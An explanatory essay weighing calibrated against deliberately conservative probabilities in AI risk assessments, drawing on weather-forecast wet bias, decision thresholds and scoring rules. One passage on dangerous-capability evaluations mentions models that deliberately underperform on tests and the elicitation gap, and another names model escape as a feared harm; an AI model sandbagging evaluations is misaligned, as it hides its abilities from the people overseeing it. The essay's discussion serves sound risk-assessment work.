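# Should AI Risk Assessments Be Deliberately Conservative or Strictly Calibrated?

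## What do "calibrated" and "conservative" mean in an AI risk assessment?

An AI risk assessment is a judgement of how likely an AI model is to contribute to serious harm and how bad that harm would be. Developers usually write one before they release a powerful model, and outside bodies review some of them. The harms that worry assessors most are rare and very large, such as a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help or a model escaping its developer's control. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that there is little data from past incidents, so most estimates have to come from modelling and expert judgement. Assessors must therefore choose whether to report the probability they believe or to lean towards overstating the risk, so that they are less likely to understate it.

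Suppose an assessor has spent a month testing a new model and talking to specialists, and now believes there is a 2% chance that the model would enable a severe attack within a year of release that would not have happened without it. The company's executives will read the assessor's figure and decide whether to release the model now or spend two more months building stronger safeguards. The assessor could write 2%, or could write 10% on the grounds that too high a number would delay the release by two months, while too low a number may lead to deaths.

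The 2% is the assessor's best estimate, which averages over everything the assessor is unsure of. Suppose the assessor sees a one-in-nine chance that the tests badly understated the model's abilities. The chance of an attack is 10% if they did and 1% if they did not, so the average is (1 × 10% + 8 × 1%) / 9, or 2%. The best estimate therefore already accounts for the worry about the tests, which makes it twice the 1% that applies in the most likely case. An assessor who writes 10% instead is reporting the bad possibility as though it were certain. That is a conservative estimate, meaning one deliberately set higher than the risk the assessor believes is there.

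### Calibration

"Calibrated" describes a set of probabilities. An assessor is calibrated if about 10% of the events they rate at 10% happen, about 70% of the events they rate at 70% happen, and so on. As Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* points out, a single outcome can refute only a probability of 0% or 100%. If the company releases the model and a year passes without an attack, the 2% assessor gave that outcome a 98% chance and a sincere 10% assessor would have given it 90%, so the outcome provides little evidence about which probability was more accurate.

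A long record does separate them. In the table, three invented assessors put probabilities on the same 500 events, of which 50 happened.

| Assessor | Probability written | Events given that probability | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 2% | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Discerning | 20% | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Discerning | 75% | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Base-rate | 10% | 500 | 50 | 10% |
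| Conservative | 10% | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Conservative | 40% | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Conservative | 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% |

The discerning assessor and the base-rate assessor are both perfectly calibrated. But the base-rate assessor knows only that a tenth of such events happen and writes 10% for each one, so nobody could use those forecasts to decide which events to prepare for. The conservative assessor knows as much as the discerning one but exaggerates every probability.

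A standard measure called the Brier score shows how these qualities trade off. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out in 1973 how to split it:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how well an assessor sorts likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the events, and is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090 for all three assessors. The base-rate assessor has no calibration error and no resolution, and scores 0.090. The discerning assessor has a resolution of 0.040 and scores 0.050. The conservative assessor has the same resolution but a calibration error of 0.012, and scores 0.062. The conservative assessor therefore does better than the perfectly calibrated base-rate assessor despite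 exaggerating every risk, although heavier exaggeration would reverse that.

Anyone who knows the conservative assessor's rule can also undo it and recover the 2%. But a reader who sees only "10%" can't tell whether it is the base-rate assessor's figure, where one event in ten happens, or the conservative assessor's, where one in fifty does. Weather forecasters can find out by comparing thousands of rain forecasts with the actual weather, but people who assess AI models have no comparable record.

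### Two opposite uses of "conservative"

In early 1939, soon after physicists learned that uranium atoms split, Leo Szilard wanted to keep secret the possibility of a chain reaction, and with it a bomb. Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* say that Enrico Fermi called this a "remote possibility". Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% "is not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming it would happen and taking every precaution. That March, Szilard and Walter Zinn found that splitting uranium releases the neutrons a chain reaction needs. Their finding shows what was at stake in treating 10% as remote, though it doesn't show that Fermi's estimate was wrong, since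 events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

Szilard uses "conservative" as a safety engineer would, to mean assuming the worse case and building for it. Fermi's usage is close to the scientific habit of not asserting an effect until the evidence is strong. This habit reduces false alarms (false positives, or Type I errors) but increases missed effects (false negatives, or Type II errors). When the effect is a danger, scientists' caution can lead them to understate it. According to CIRES (2014), an environmental research institute at the University of Colorado, William Anderegg and colleagues argued that climate papers and assessments may err too far on the side of caution, and that understating the effects of climate change could be as harmful as overstating them.

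Both kinds of conservatism appear in discussions of AI risk. The essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* separates conservative predictions from conservative decisions, using an illustration that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, gave in 2001. For a planned toll bridge, a conservative revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineering design assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. A forecast that AI will have only modest effects sounds conservative in the first sense, but it is reckless in the second if nobody prepares for larger ones. A commenter on the essay gave another example from early in the COVID pandemic, when many people, including epidemiologists, said that evidence for masks was lacking and did not suggest wearing them anyway. They applied a cautious standard for belief to a decision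 that called for a different kind of caution.

The accountant and the engineer may agree entirely about the likely traffic but have different loss functions, which are rules for how bad each kind and size of error is. The engineer's loss function is asymmetric, meaning that an error in one direction is worse than an equal error in the other. Using too little steel could make the bridge collapse, which is worse than wasting money on too much.

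Unequal costs also determine a decision threshold, the probability of harm above which taking a precaution costs less, on average, than going without it. Suppose the executives' threshold for the two-month delay is 5%. A report of 2% leads to release, and a report of 10% leads to delay. If the threshold were 1%, both reports would lead to delay, and if it were 15%, both would lead to release. In either case, the assessor's choice of number would not affect what the company does about this model.

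### Where caution can enter an assessment

Assessors can introduce caution when they choose which threat to study, well before they estimate a probability. They can study what a lone amateur might do with the model, or a well-funded team, or a hostile state. Assuming a more capable attacker tends to produce more alarming findings. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies seemed to look mostly at whether a model could cause large-scale harm and much less at how likely that harm was, which can make their rules stricter than the risk warrants.

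A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example by assisting with a biological weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes versions ranging from question sets to trials in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of weapon-making steps, some with the model and some without.

A model may score below its ability because it refused to answer or deliberately underperformed, or because the testers did not draw out its full ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in testing and what it could do with better prompting, tools or training. The public log of changes to Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of the company's tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers.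 Testing more thoroughly to close the gap makes an assessment more accurate, but the assessment becomes conservative only when the assessor allows for a larger gap than they expect.

Conservatism can also enter through the inputs to the calculation. Koessler and colleagues mention splitting a biological attack into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, and giving each step to separate assessors. Suppose an attack needs all five, and each has a 46% chance of success once the steps before it have succeeded. The chance of the whole attack is 0.46 to the fifth power, or about 2%. If each assessor cautiously writes 63%, the result is about 10%, which is five times too high even though no single estimate is wildly exaggerated.

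Inputs can also be poor without being biased in any direction. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and found that a survey about use of the model provided little evidence about overall risk. METR based this partly on its earlier research, which showed how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

After the inputs comes the reported number, where the assessor of the invented case chooses between 2% and 10%.

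Developers can also be cautious in setting the threshold for action. Many have policies that set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. If a developer deliberately sets its threshold below the level at which it expects harm, the gap between the two is a safety margin. The executives in the invented case could add a similar margin by delaying release whenever the estimated probability is above 1%, and the assessor could still report 2%.

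Finally, a company can be conservative in its safeguards. It can leave the 2% estimate and its threshold unchanged but build more protection than that estimate would require, with independent layers so that one failure does not let an attacker through. The bridge engineer does the same by making the steel stronger without changing the traffic forecast.

The dispute over calibration and conservatism is mainly about the reported number, and how people read that number depends partly on the document it appears in. Few people object to cautious thresholds or strong safeguards in principle, though people disagree about how much to spend on them.

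A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case treats the system as unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise. The paper's sample safety case has to show that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A risk report sets out the evidence for and against risk, and often includes a judgement of the risk level, whether high or low. The essay *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* would accept a report that made no specific claim about the level, as long as it gave readers the evidence they needed to judge for themselves.

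### The two positions

People who want strict calibration hold that decision-makers need an undistorted probability. The executives have to weigh the 2% against other dangers and the drawbacks of delay, which they cannot do if the figure contains an unknown amount of caution. Supporters of calibration also argue that a low number need not make people complacent. In an October 2005 survey, public health experts generally saw about a 10% chance that H5N1 bird flu would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. With an expected death rate of 15% among those infected, that was reason enough for alarm. Technology experts in the same survey gave higher figures, and Issues in Science and Technology suggests that they had probably noticed the health experts' alarm and taken it for a high probability. On this view, the assessor should write 2%, explain how bad a severe attack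 would be, and let the executives decide how much precaution to take.

People who want conservative estimates argue that underestimating risk does more harm than overestimating it, and that errors tend to be underestimates. A test can easily miss an ability that a determined attacker would later draw out. Companies also benefit from low figures, and Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on acceptable risk may encourage artificially low estimates because the estimates are so subjective. Busy executives with a release date may read 2% as "no". The assessor knows better than anyone how limited the evidence is, and cannot count on later readers to allow for it. They conclude that the assessor should write 10%, and accept that if many models receive that figure, far fewer than one in ten of them will lead to an attack.

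## Why have weather forecasters overstated the chance of rain?

American weather services give the chance of rain as a percentage, and by the next evening anyone can see whether it rained. Few other professions leave such a clear record of whether they exaggerate. Some forecasters have predicted more rain than fell, a tendency meteorologists call wet bias. A deliberate wet bias is a conservative estimate, made publicly every day with little more at stake than getting wet.

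### The Weather Channel's low forecasts

The Weather Channel, a cable network, reached more than 87 million American households in the mid-2000s. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected forecasts from its website every day for 14 months, starting in November 2004. They chose one city in each state and recorded the chance of rain for that day and each of the next nine. They excluded eight cities because the nearest weather station was too far away, leaving 42 cities and 169,163 forecasts. Each forecast covered 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., and a day counted as wet if at least a hundredth of an inch fell in those hours.

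The worst same-day errors were in the low forecasts. When the website gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. The site gave this forecast 4,930 times, more often than any other, and rain followed about 270 times instead of the expected total of nearly 1,000. If the true chance had been 20%, the share of wet days would almost certainly have been between 18.5% and 21.5%, so bad luck can't explain the gap. Same-day forecasts of 0%, 10% and 30% also failed the test for calibration. Forecasts from 40% to 90% passed, and Bickel and Kim concluded that people could take them at face value. Forecasts of 100% failed, although a single dry day is enough to make them fail.

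The channel exaggerated small chances of rain and reported larger ones accurately. It also exaggerated more from April to September, when the average same-day forecast was a 26.2% chance of rain and rain fell 17.6% of the time, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. From October to March the gap was 2.9 points.

Bickel and Kim also found that the website's forecasts for eight days ahead gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times but a 50% chance only 95 times. In a later paper, they and a third author explained that the channel avoided 50% intentionally because it believed people would take "50%" to mean that the forecaster had no idea. But rain fell on only about a fifth of days, so a real 50% chance would have been more than twice the usual risk, which is useful to know. The 60% forecasts were far too high. In the forecasts for nine days ahead, rain followed no more than 32% of those at any level,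 including 60%.

### Was the government better calibrated?

That later paper, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), compared The Weather Channel with the National Weather Service, the government agency, and with CustomWeather, which supplies forecasts to other businesses. It used 12.8 million forecasts for 734 weather stations, gathered between November 2008 and October 2010. The table gives the average forecast minus the actual frequency of rain, in percentage points, so a plus sign means a wet bias. The first figure in each pair is for October to March and the second for April to September.

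| Days ahead | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.7 / −3.0 | +3.2 / +0.6 | −3.0 / −6.4 |
| 2 | −3.1 / −4.5 | +1.5 / −0.2 | −0.7 / −1.5 |
| 3 | −5.0 / −6.0 | −2.0 / −2.6 | −0.8 / −1.7 |
| 7 | no data | −5.0 / −4.3 | −2.1 / −4.2 |
| 8 | no data | +2.3 / +2.8 | −1.4 / −3.9 |

For forecasts one day ahead, the Weather Service had the smallest average error in the cool months and The Weather Channel had the smallest in the warm months. CustomWeather had the smallest average error from three to seven days ahead. Most of the errors were understatements of the chance of rain, including all of the Weather Service's and CustomWeather's.

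A small average error can hide large errors, though, because forecasts that are too high cancel forecasts that are too low. The Weather Channel's average one-day error in summer was small, yet when it gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, rain fell 84% of the time. An earlier conference paper by Bickel, Floehr and Kim, covering the first of the two years, found that The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts of 20% and below were still badly miscalibrated.

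The Weather Service's forecasts were better than their averages suggest. In the warm months, its next-day forecasts of 10% and 90% were well calibrated and those of 20% and 30% were very close, while those from 40% to 80% were about five percentage points too low. Part of its dry bias comes from how the researchers recorded the forecasts. The agency's website left the space blank when the chance was 0%, and usually when it was 10%, and the researchers recorded every blank as 0%. They also had about a quarter of a million of the agency's forecasts for each season and number of days ahead, so they could detect errors too small for people to notice in everyday use.

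The Weather Service's forecasts were also more skilful than The Weather Channel's from one to three days ahead. Skill here is the percentage by which a provider's Brier score improved on that of someone who always forecasts the average frequency of rain. One day ahead in the cool months, the Weather Service scored 47% and The Weather Channel 42%. The Weather Service had an advantage of up to three hours in western states because its forecast period began earlier in the day, but it also scored higher in the Northeast, where the periods were identical. Most of the score came from resolution, the ability to sort wet days from dry ones, which for the Weather Service was about ten times as large as the penalty for poor calibration. A forecaster can therefore be somewhat biased and still be the most useful available, like the conservative assessor who beat the base-rate assessor in the invented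 example.

### Did forecasters do it on purpose?

The best evidence that the overstatement was deliberate comes from Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel. He told the statistician Nate Silver that with "zero bias in precipitation, we'd probably be in trouble". Silver interviewed him for the 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* and for a magazine article excerpted in *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012). A reader's comment on Econlib (2014) quotes a passage from the book in which Silver calls the bias deliberate and says the channel was willing to admit it.

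That is good evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between 5.5% and 20% was deliberate. Rose had also explained the channel's procedure to Bickel and Kim, who thought the bias in the low forecasts could be a by-product of the channel's software. Forecasters changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than typing in percentages. The software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. Anything up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated all low chances of rain as nearly the same.

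Both explanations may be right. A company that expects complaints about unexpected rain but not about unexpected sunshine has little reason to fix a tool that overstates the chance of rain. The summer pattern fits both explanations, since isolated thunderstorms and picnics are both more common in summer.

The long-range forecasts show why overstating rain on average is weak evidence that forecasters meant to do so. People at the channel rarely edited forecasts more than six days ahead, so those numbers came almost entirely from computers. Yet in the 2004–2006 data, the eight-day forecasts were 5.2 points too high on average, the same as the same-day forecasts that people did edit. One of the channel's rules should even have lowered its numbers. The channel used the highest hourly chance of rain as the chance for the whole twelve-hour daytime period, though the chance of rain at some point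 in that period can't be lower than the chance in any single hour and can be higher.

Some forecasters have instead understated the chance of rain. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) followed forecasts in Oklahoma City from January 1994 to March 1995. Two media outlets gave numerical chances of rain up to seven days ahead, and both had a dry bias. Rain fell on about 12% of the days for which they had forecast 0%. Seven days ahead, rain was about as likely after one outlet's 0% forecasts (20%) as after its 20% forecasts (19%). If fear of blame always produced a wet bias, these outlets should have had one too. Silver's claim that most commercial forecasts lean towards rain also fits poorly with CustomWeather's results. However, he added that the bias grows as forecasts get closer to the consumer, and CustomWeather sells mainly to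 companies.

### The local television figure

Writers on forecasting often say that when local television forecasters called rain certain, it rained only about 70% of the time. Graph Paper Diaries' *The Signal and the Noise Chapter 4* (2016) gives the figure as 68%, compared with 92% for The Weather Channel and 98% for the National Weather Service. These numbers come from Silver's book, where the local figure is based on J. Eggleston's study of Kansas City stations.

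According to PRI's *Bad weather* (2008), the study began when a fifth-grade teacher asked Eggleston's daughter Stefanie to record the temperature and rainfall at home for a week. She and her father, who liked statistics, set a video recorder to tape the 10 p.m. news on every local network and compared the forecasts with the weather for seven months. Their record is useful because the stations kept none of their own, but it covers only one city for 220 days. Retellings have applied the results to local stations in general and sometimes changed the numbers. According to Gizmodo's *Why Do We Force Weather Forecasters to Lie to Us?*, for example, it rained on 70% of the days for which local stations forecast an 80% chance.

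Eggleston also asked the stations about accuracy, and the blog Overcoming Bias quotes some of the answers. Every manager and meteorologist said that accuracy mattered, but none could describe any steps to measure it. One manager said that in hiring, "presentation takes precedence over accuracy". These answers are evidence of indifference more than of caution. People who never compare their forecasts with the weather don't know how far they exaggerate. Rounding 70% up to 100% also protects few viewers, since most people who hear "70%" would take an umbrella anyway.

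### Whose costs does the bias serve?

According to Silver, forecasters overstate the chance of rain because people curse them when rain ruins a picnic but treat an unexpectedly fine day as a bonus. Curry, a climate scientist, interprets the bias more charitably. She sees the high forecasts as a precaution based on what matters to the user, since carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a minor inconvenience and getting caught in the rain is worse.

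Whether an overstated forecast helps someone depends on how much they mind getting wet. Someone for whom a soaking is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella all day should carry one when the chance of rain is above 10%, their decision threshold. If the chance is 5.5% but the forecast is 20%, they will take an umbrella they should have left at home. Over many such days, they carry it about 18 times for each soaking they avoid, so they accept 18 units of bother to avoid 10. Someone for whom a soaking is thirty times as bad as carrying the umbrella would take it at 5.5% anyway, so the higher number doesn't help them.

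Exaggerated forecasts do help people who treat any small chance as no chance. Gizmodo defends the bias by arguing that nobody heeds a 10% chance, so forecasters mark it up to 20%, and the public ends up better prepared and often pleasantly surprised. This is the best case for exaggeration, because it corrects a mistake by the audience. But it works only if the audience keeps making that mistake, and regular viewers may learn that "20%" almost never brings rain and start to ignore that too. The forecaster also has to guess how much each listener discounts small chances, and some don't discount them at all.

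The forecaster gains by overstating the chance of rain in each of these cases. After a well-calibrated 5.5% forecast, it still rains about one time in eighteen, and the people who get wet will complain even though the forecast was sound. People don't complain about carrying an umbrella they didn't need. Stations also have a financial incentive to exaggerate. Next TV's *Is Your Weatherman Off the Mark?* estimates that news brings in 35% to 40% of a typical station's revenue and that weather accounts for about 30% of that, or more than a tenth of the total. It adds that breathless teasers about extreme weather draw viewers, so a station can profit from exaggeration even if nobody blames it for a missed storm.

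Forecasters' avoidance of 50% helps to separate their own interest from the public's. In the passage quoted on Econlib, Silver writes that commercial forecasters rarely give exactly 50% because it sounds indecisive, and instead go up to 60% or down to 40%. Moving some forecasts down can't be a precaution against rain. It makes the forecaster look more decisive and gives the public a worse number. This bias also has the clearest evidence of intent, which counts against assuming that the wet bias was mainly for the public's benefit.

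### False alarms and trust

People forgive a false alarm about rain because it barely inconveniences them, but they are less forgiving when the precautions are disruptive. Michigan Public's *Lessons from a bad weather forecast* (2026) describes how forecasters predicted hail, tornadoes and hurricane-force gusts for Washington, D.C., on March 16, 2026. Schools closed, airlines cancelled flights and mayors declared emergencies, but the city got little more than a light mist. Matthew Cappucci, a local meteorologist, publicly called it a "HORRIBLE forecast", especially his own. A storm with an 80% chance fails to arrive one time in five, so one failed forecast doesn't show that anyone exaggerated. The episode does show that forecasters can be blamed for a false alarm as well as a missed storm, depending on what people gave up to prepare.

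Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, used a game about icy roads to test whether false alarms make people ignore forecasts. Participants played a manager who decides each night whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a much larger penalty if the temperature drops below freezing. In experiments published in 2012, some participants saw only a forecast of the overnight low, some also received advice on whether to salt, and some saw the uncertainty in the forecast as a number. Those who saw the number trusted the forecast more and made better decisions overall, salting more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, people with conventional forecasts became reluctant to act, but this effect was weaker among those who saw the uncertainty as a number.

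In a second study, published in 2015, LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often the advice to salt roads turned out to be a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. Reducing the rate slightly did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how good their decisions were. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both.

These results don't fully support either side. They suggest that slightly favouring warnings does little damage but heavily favouring them does harm. However, the 2015 study varied the advice, while The Weather Channel biased the probability. The finding that people decide better with a probability gives forecasters a reason to report it accurately, even if they also recommend action well before rain or ice becomes likely.

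In April 1997 the Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52. According to Curry's excerpts from Silver's article, the agency's past errors implied about a 35% chance of the river overtopping them. The forecasters gave the public only the 49-foot figure, and later told researchers they had feared the public would lose confidence in them if they mentioned any uncertainty. The river crested at 54 feet and damaged or destroyed more than three-quarters of the city's homes. Sandbags on the flood walls might have prevented much of the damage. A deliberately high forecast of 53 feet might have prompted the city to act, but an honest forecast of 49 feet with a one-in-three chance of flooding might have done the same, and the city would also have known how likely the flood was.

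### How far the comparison goes

Errors in rain forecasts can be detected sooner than errors in AI risk assessments. Suppose the true frequency of rain after one city's 20% forecasts is 5.5%. By the standard Bickel and Kim used, about sixty such forecasts would reveal the error, which would take about seven months at the rate the channel issued them. Anyone who discovers the bias can then read "20%" as 5.5%. Assessors of AI catastrophes have no comparable record, so an exaggerated estimate could go uncorrected indefinitely.

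The stakes are also higher with AI. Wet bias leads people to carry umbrellas they don't need and cancel a few picnics, which is partly why it could last for years without much protest. AI could do much more harm than rain, which strengthens the case for taking precautions even when the probability is low. But false alarms about AI are also harder to dismiss, because they can delay a useful model.

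The pressures that led The Weather Channel to overstate the chance of rain could lead an AI developer to understate risk. A television forecaster who understates the chance of rain gets complaints the next day, while one who overstates it rarely does. For a company assessing its own model, a high estimate has an immediate and visible cost in delayed revenue. A low estimate of a rare disaster will usually seem right, because the disaster usually won't happen.

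## When do unequal costs justify a higher number?

People who favour conservative estimates often argue for raising the number because a missed disaster is usually far worse than an unnecessary precaution. Unequal costs do lower the probability at which someone should act. But they don't change how likely the harm is, so they don't justify raising its estimated probability. They can justify a deliberately high forecast when a planner needs a single number for a quantity, such as how many hospital beds a city will need.

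### The decision threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C and completely prevents a loss of L. Anyone who takes it pays C whatever happens. Anyone who goes without pays L if the harm occurs and nothing if it doesn't, so with a probability of harm p they pay p × L on average. The precaution is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C / L

If C is 1 and L is 20, the decision threshold is 5%. At a 2% chance of harm, the expected loss without the precaution is 0.4, which is less than C, so the precaution isn't worth taking. At 10%, the expected loss is 2, so the precaution is worth taking. The person takes it even though they believe the harm is 90% likely not to happen, and nobody has to exaggerate the risk to persuade them. If L were 1,000, the threshold would be 0.1%.

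Meteorologists have used this model since at least 1950, according to Wilks's *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. Some road agencies have thresholds close to zero. The National Research Council's *Uncertainty in Decision Making* (2006) mentions agencies that treat their roads if there is any chance of precipitation, because the consequences of ice are severe.

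Statisticians often write the threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss, which gives the same answer. With the numbers above, a false alarm wastes 1 and a miss costs 19 more than the precaution would have, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. A threshold that accounts for unequal costs only works if the probability is accurate. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) applies the formula to medical screening, where a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm and the threshold is therefore one third. One group of patients has a 40% chance of disease, so doctors should treat them as ill. But an overconfident statistical model gives them a 23% chance, which is below the threshold, so the benefit of choosing the right threshold is lost.

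The formula assumes that the precaution always works. If it prevents only half of the expected loss, the threshold doubles to 10%. Safeguards on an AI model won't stop every attacker, so a company also needs to estimate how much they would help.

### One inflated forecast, three users

Suppose an assessor believes there is a 5% chance that criminals will use a new AI model to break into a given organisation's computers within a year, but publishes 20% to be safe. Three organisations read the forecast. Each can pay 1 unit for protection that would stop the attack, but a successful attack would cost them different amounts.

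| User | Loss from an attack | Decision threshold | Best choice at 5% | Choice after reading 20% | Average cost of the exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 50 | 2% | Buy | Buy | 0 |
| Clinic | 10 | 10% | Go without | Buy | 0.5 |
| Shop | 4 | 25% | Go without | Go without | 0 |

The clinic pays 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.5. As with inflated rain forecasts, among users who act on their thresholds, the inflated figure changes the decisions only of those whose thresholds lie between the real figure and the published one, and every change is for the worse. Even the hospital could overpay if the price of protection rose to 6. Protection is worth up to 2.5 to the hospital at the real risk of 5%, but it seems worth up to 10 at the published 20%, so the hospital would agree to pay 6.

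The assessor's 5% could be too low, but if the assessor thinks it probably is, then 5% isn't what they really believe, and they should publish the figure they do believe.

Forecasters do even more damage when they replace the probability with a warning. In an invented example from Wilks, bad weather arrives on 30% of days, and the forecaster announces "adverse weather" whenever its chance is at least 30%. Without a forecast, a user with a C of 1 and an L of 20 would do best to protect every day, which costs 1 per day. Following the warnings is worse for this user. It costs 1.17 per day, because the user protects on 45% of days and is caught unprotected by bad weather on another 3.6%. If the forecaster gave the actual probabilities, the user could protect whenever the chance was above 5%, which would cost 0.71 per day. Wilks describes such a forecaster as "usurping the role of the decision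 makers" without knowing their circumstances.

These results assume that users have no information except the forecast. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, pointed out on a statistics blog in 2024 that people can safely take a calibrated probability at face value only under that condition. A doctor who has met the patient may know something that a statistical model leaves out, and should combine the two, which may mean raising or lowering the probability. A commenter on her post who works on forecasting argued that people want some overforecasting of dangerous weather, because a missed storm is much worse than a false alarm. The commenter also accepted that an agency can provide this with calibrated forecasts by issuing warnings at a low probability.

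### Forecasts of a quantity

Many planners need one number for how much of something there will be. Suppose a company has to decide how many suspicious conversations with its AI model its staff should be ready to review tomorrow. The number that will need review is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. Each conversation the staff can't get to costs the company 9, and each review it has staffed but doesn't need costs 1.

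Let a be the cost of each unit of underestimate and b the cost of each unit of overestimate. Raising the forecast by one saves a if the actual number turns out to be higher than the forecast, and wastes b if it turns out to be lower. Raising it is worthwhile until these balance:

a × (chance the actual number is higher) = b × (chance it is lower)

The average cost is lowest when the chance that the actual number falls below the planned one equals a / (a + b). With a at 9 and b at 1, that chance is 0.9, so the company should plan for the 90th percentile, which here is 900. Planning for 900 costs 450 on average, compared with 1,250 for the middle value of 500. Planning for either 800 or 1,000 costs 500, so too much caution also adds cost.

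In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969), the economist Clive Granger observed that errors in business and economics often cost more in one direction than the other. He suggested adding a constant to the usual forecast, which he called useful although not optimal. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) shows that the right amount to add depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. If errors follow a bell curve and underestimates cost nine times as much as overestimates, the best forecast is about 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation doubles, the forecaster should add twice as much, or four times as much if the cost of underestimates grows exponentially with their size.

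Christoffersen and Diebold also found that when uncertainty is unusually low, adding a constant amount can be worse than adding nothing. Multiplying every estimate by five has the same problem, because it adds as much caution to well-understood risks as to poorly understood ones.

The 900 in the staffing example is a good number as long as it is labeled "90th percentile". A reader who mistook it for the average would be off by 400. For another planner, whose errors cost 1 per unit in both directions, the average cost would be 410 using 900 and only 250 using 500. In a later paper, *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* (1999), Granger concluded that forecasters generally need to provide the whole range of possible values with their probabilities, which lets each user find the number that suits their own costs. A label also lets anyone test the forecast, because over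 many days the actual number should fall below the 90th percentile about nine times in ten.

### Rewarding an honest forecast

An organisation might try to discourage underestimates by penalising its assessors more heavily when harm follows a low forecast. Whether this improves forecasts depends on the scoring rule, the formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty or reward. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) defines a scoring rule as proper if people minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a larger expected penalty.

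The Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between probabilities and outcomes, is strictly proper. An assessor who believes the probability is p but reports r expects a penalty of

p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = p × (1 − p) + (r − p)²

The assessor can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when r equals p. An assessor who believes the probability is 2% expects a penalty of 0.0196 for writing 2% and 0.0260 for writing 10%. Other scoring rules can reward dishonesty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome instead of its square, the same assessor would do best to write 0%.

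If the organisation multiplies the Brier penalty by five whenever the harm occurs, an assessor who believes the risk is 2% minimises the expected penalty by reporting about 9.3%. The scoring rule now rewards a conservative estimate, and anyone who doesn't know about the multiplier will misread it. Meteorologists call the assessor's adjustment hedging, which Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) define as forecasting something other than one's true belief.

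*Evaluating Probabilities* (Winkler, 1994) showed that a scoring rule can be asymmetric without encouraging hedging. Under the Brier score, a perfectly calibrated assessor expects the worst results on events with a 50% chance. An assessor of rare events can therefore get an excellent score just by repeating the base rate, the share of such events that usually happen. If 1% of models cause harm, someone who writes 1% for every model has an average penalty of only 0.0099 without distinguishing the harmful models from the rest. To measure skill better, Winkler designed rules that put the worst expected score at the base rate instead of at 50%, and he tried one of them on rain forecasts from the National Weather Service.

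Winkler's version of the Brier score measures how much better a forecast does than the base rate, then divides by a constant that differs for forecasts above and below it. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) explains that a calibrated assessor expects 0 for repeating the base rate and 1 for forecasts that are certain and correct, and that the rule remains strictly proper. If the base rate is 10% and an assessor believes that one model's risk is 2%, the assessor expects a score of 0.64 for writing 2%, 0.55 for 5%, 0 for 10%, and slightly less than 0 for 20%. Conservative estimates therefore lower the expected score under Winkler's rule, as they do under the Brier score.

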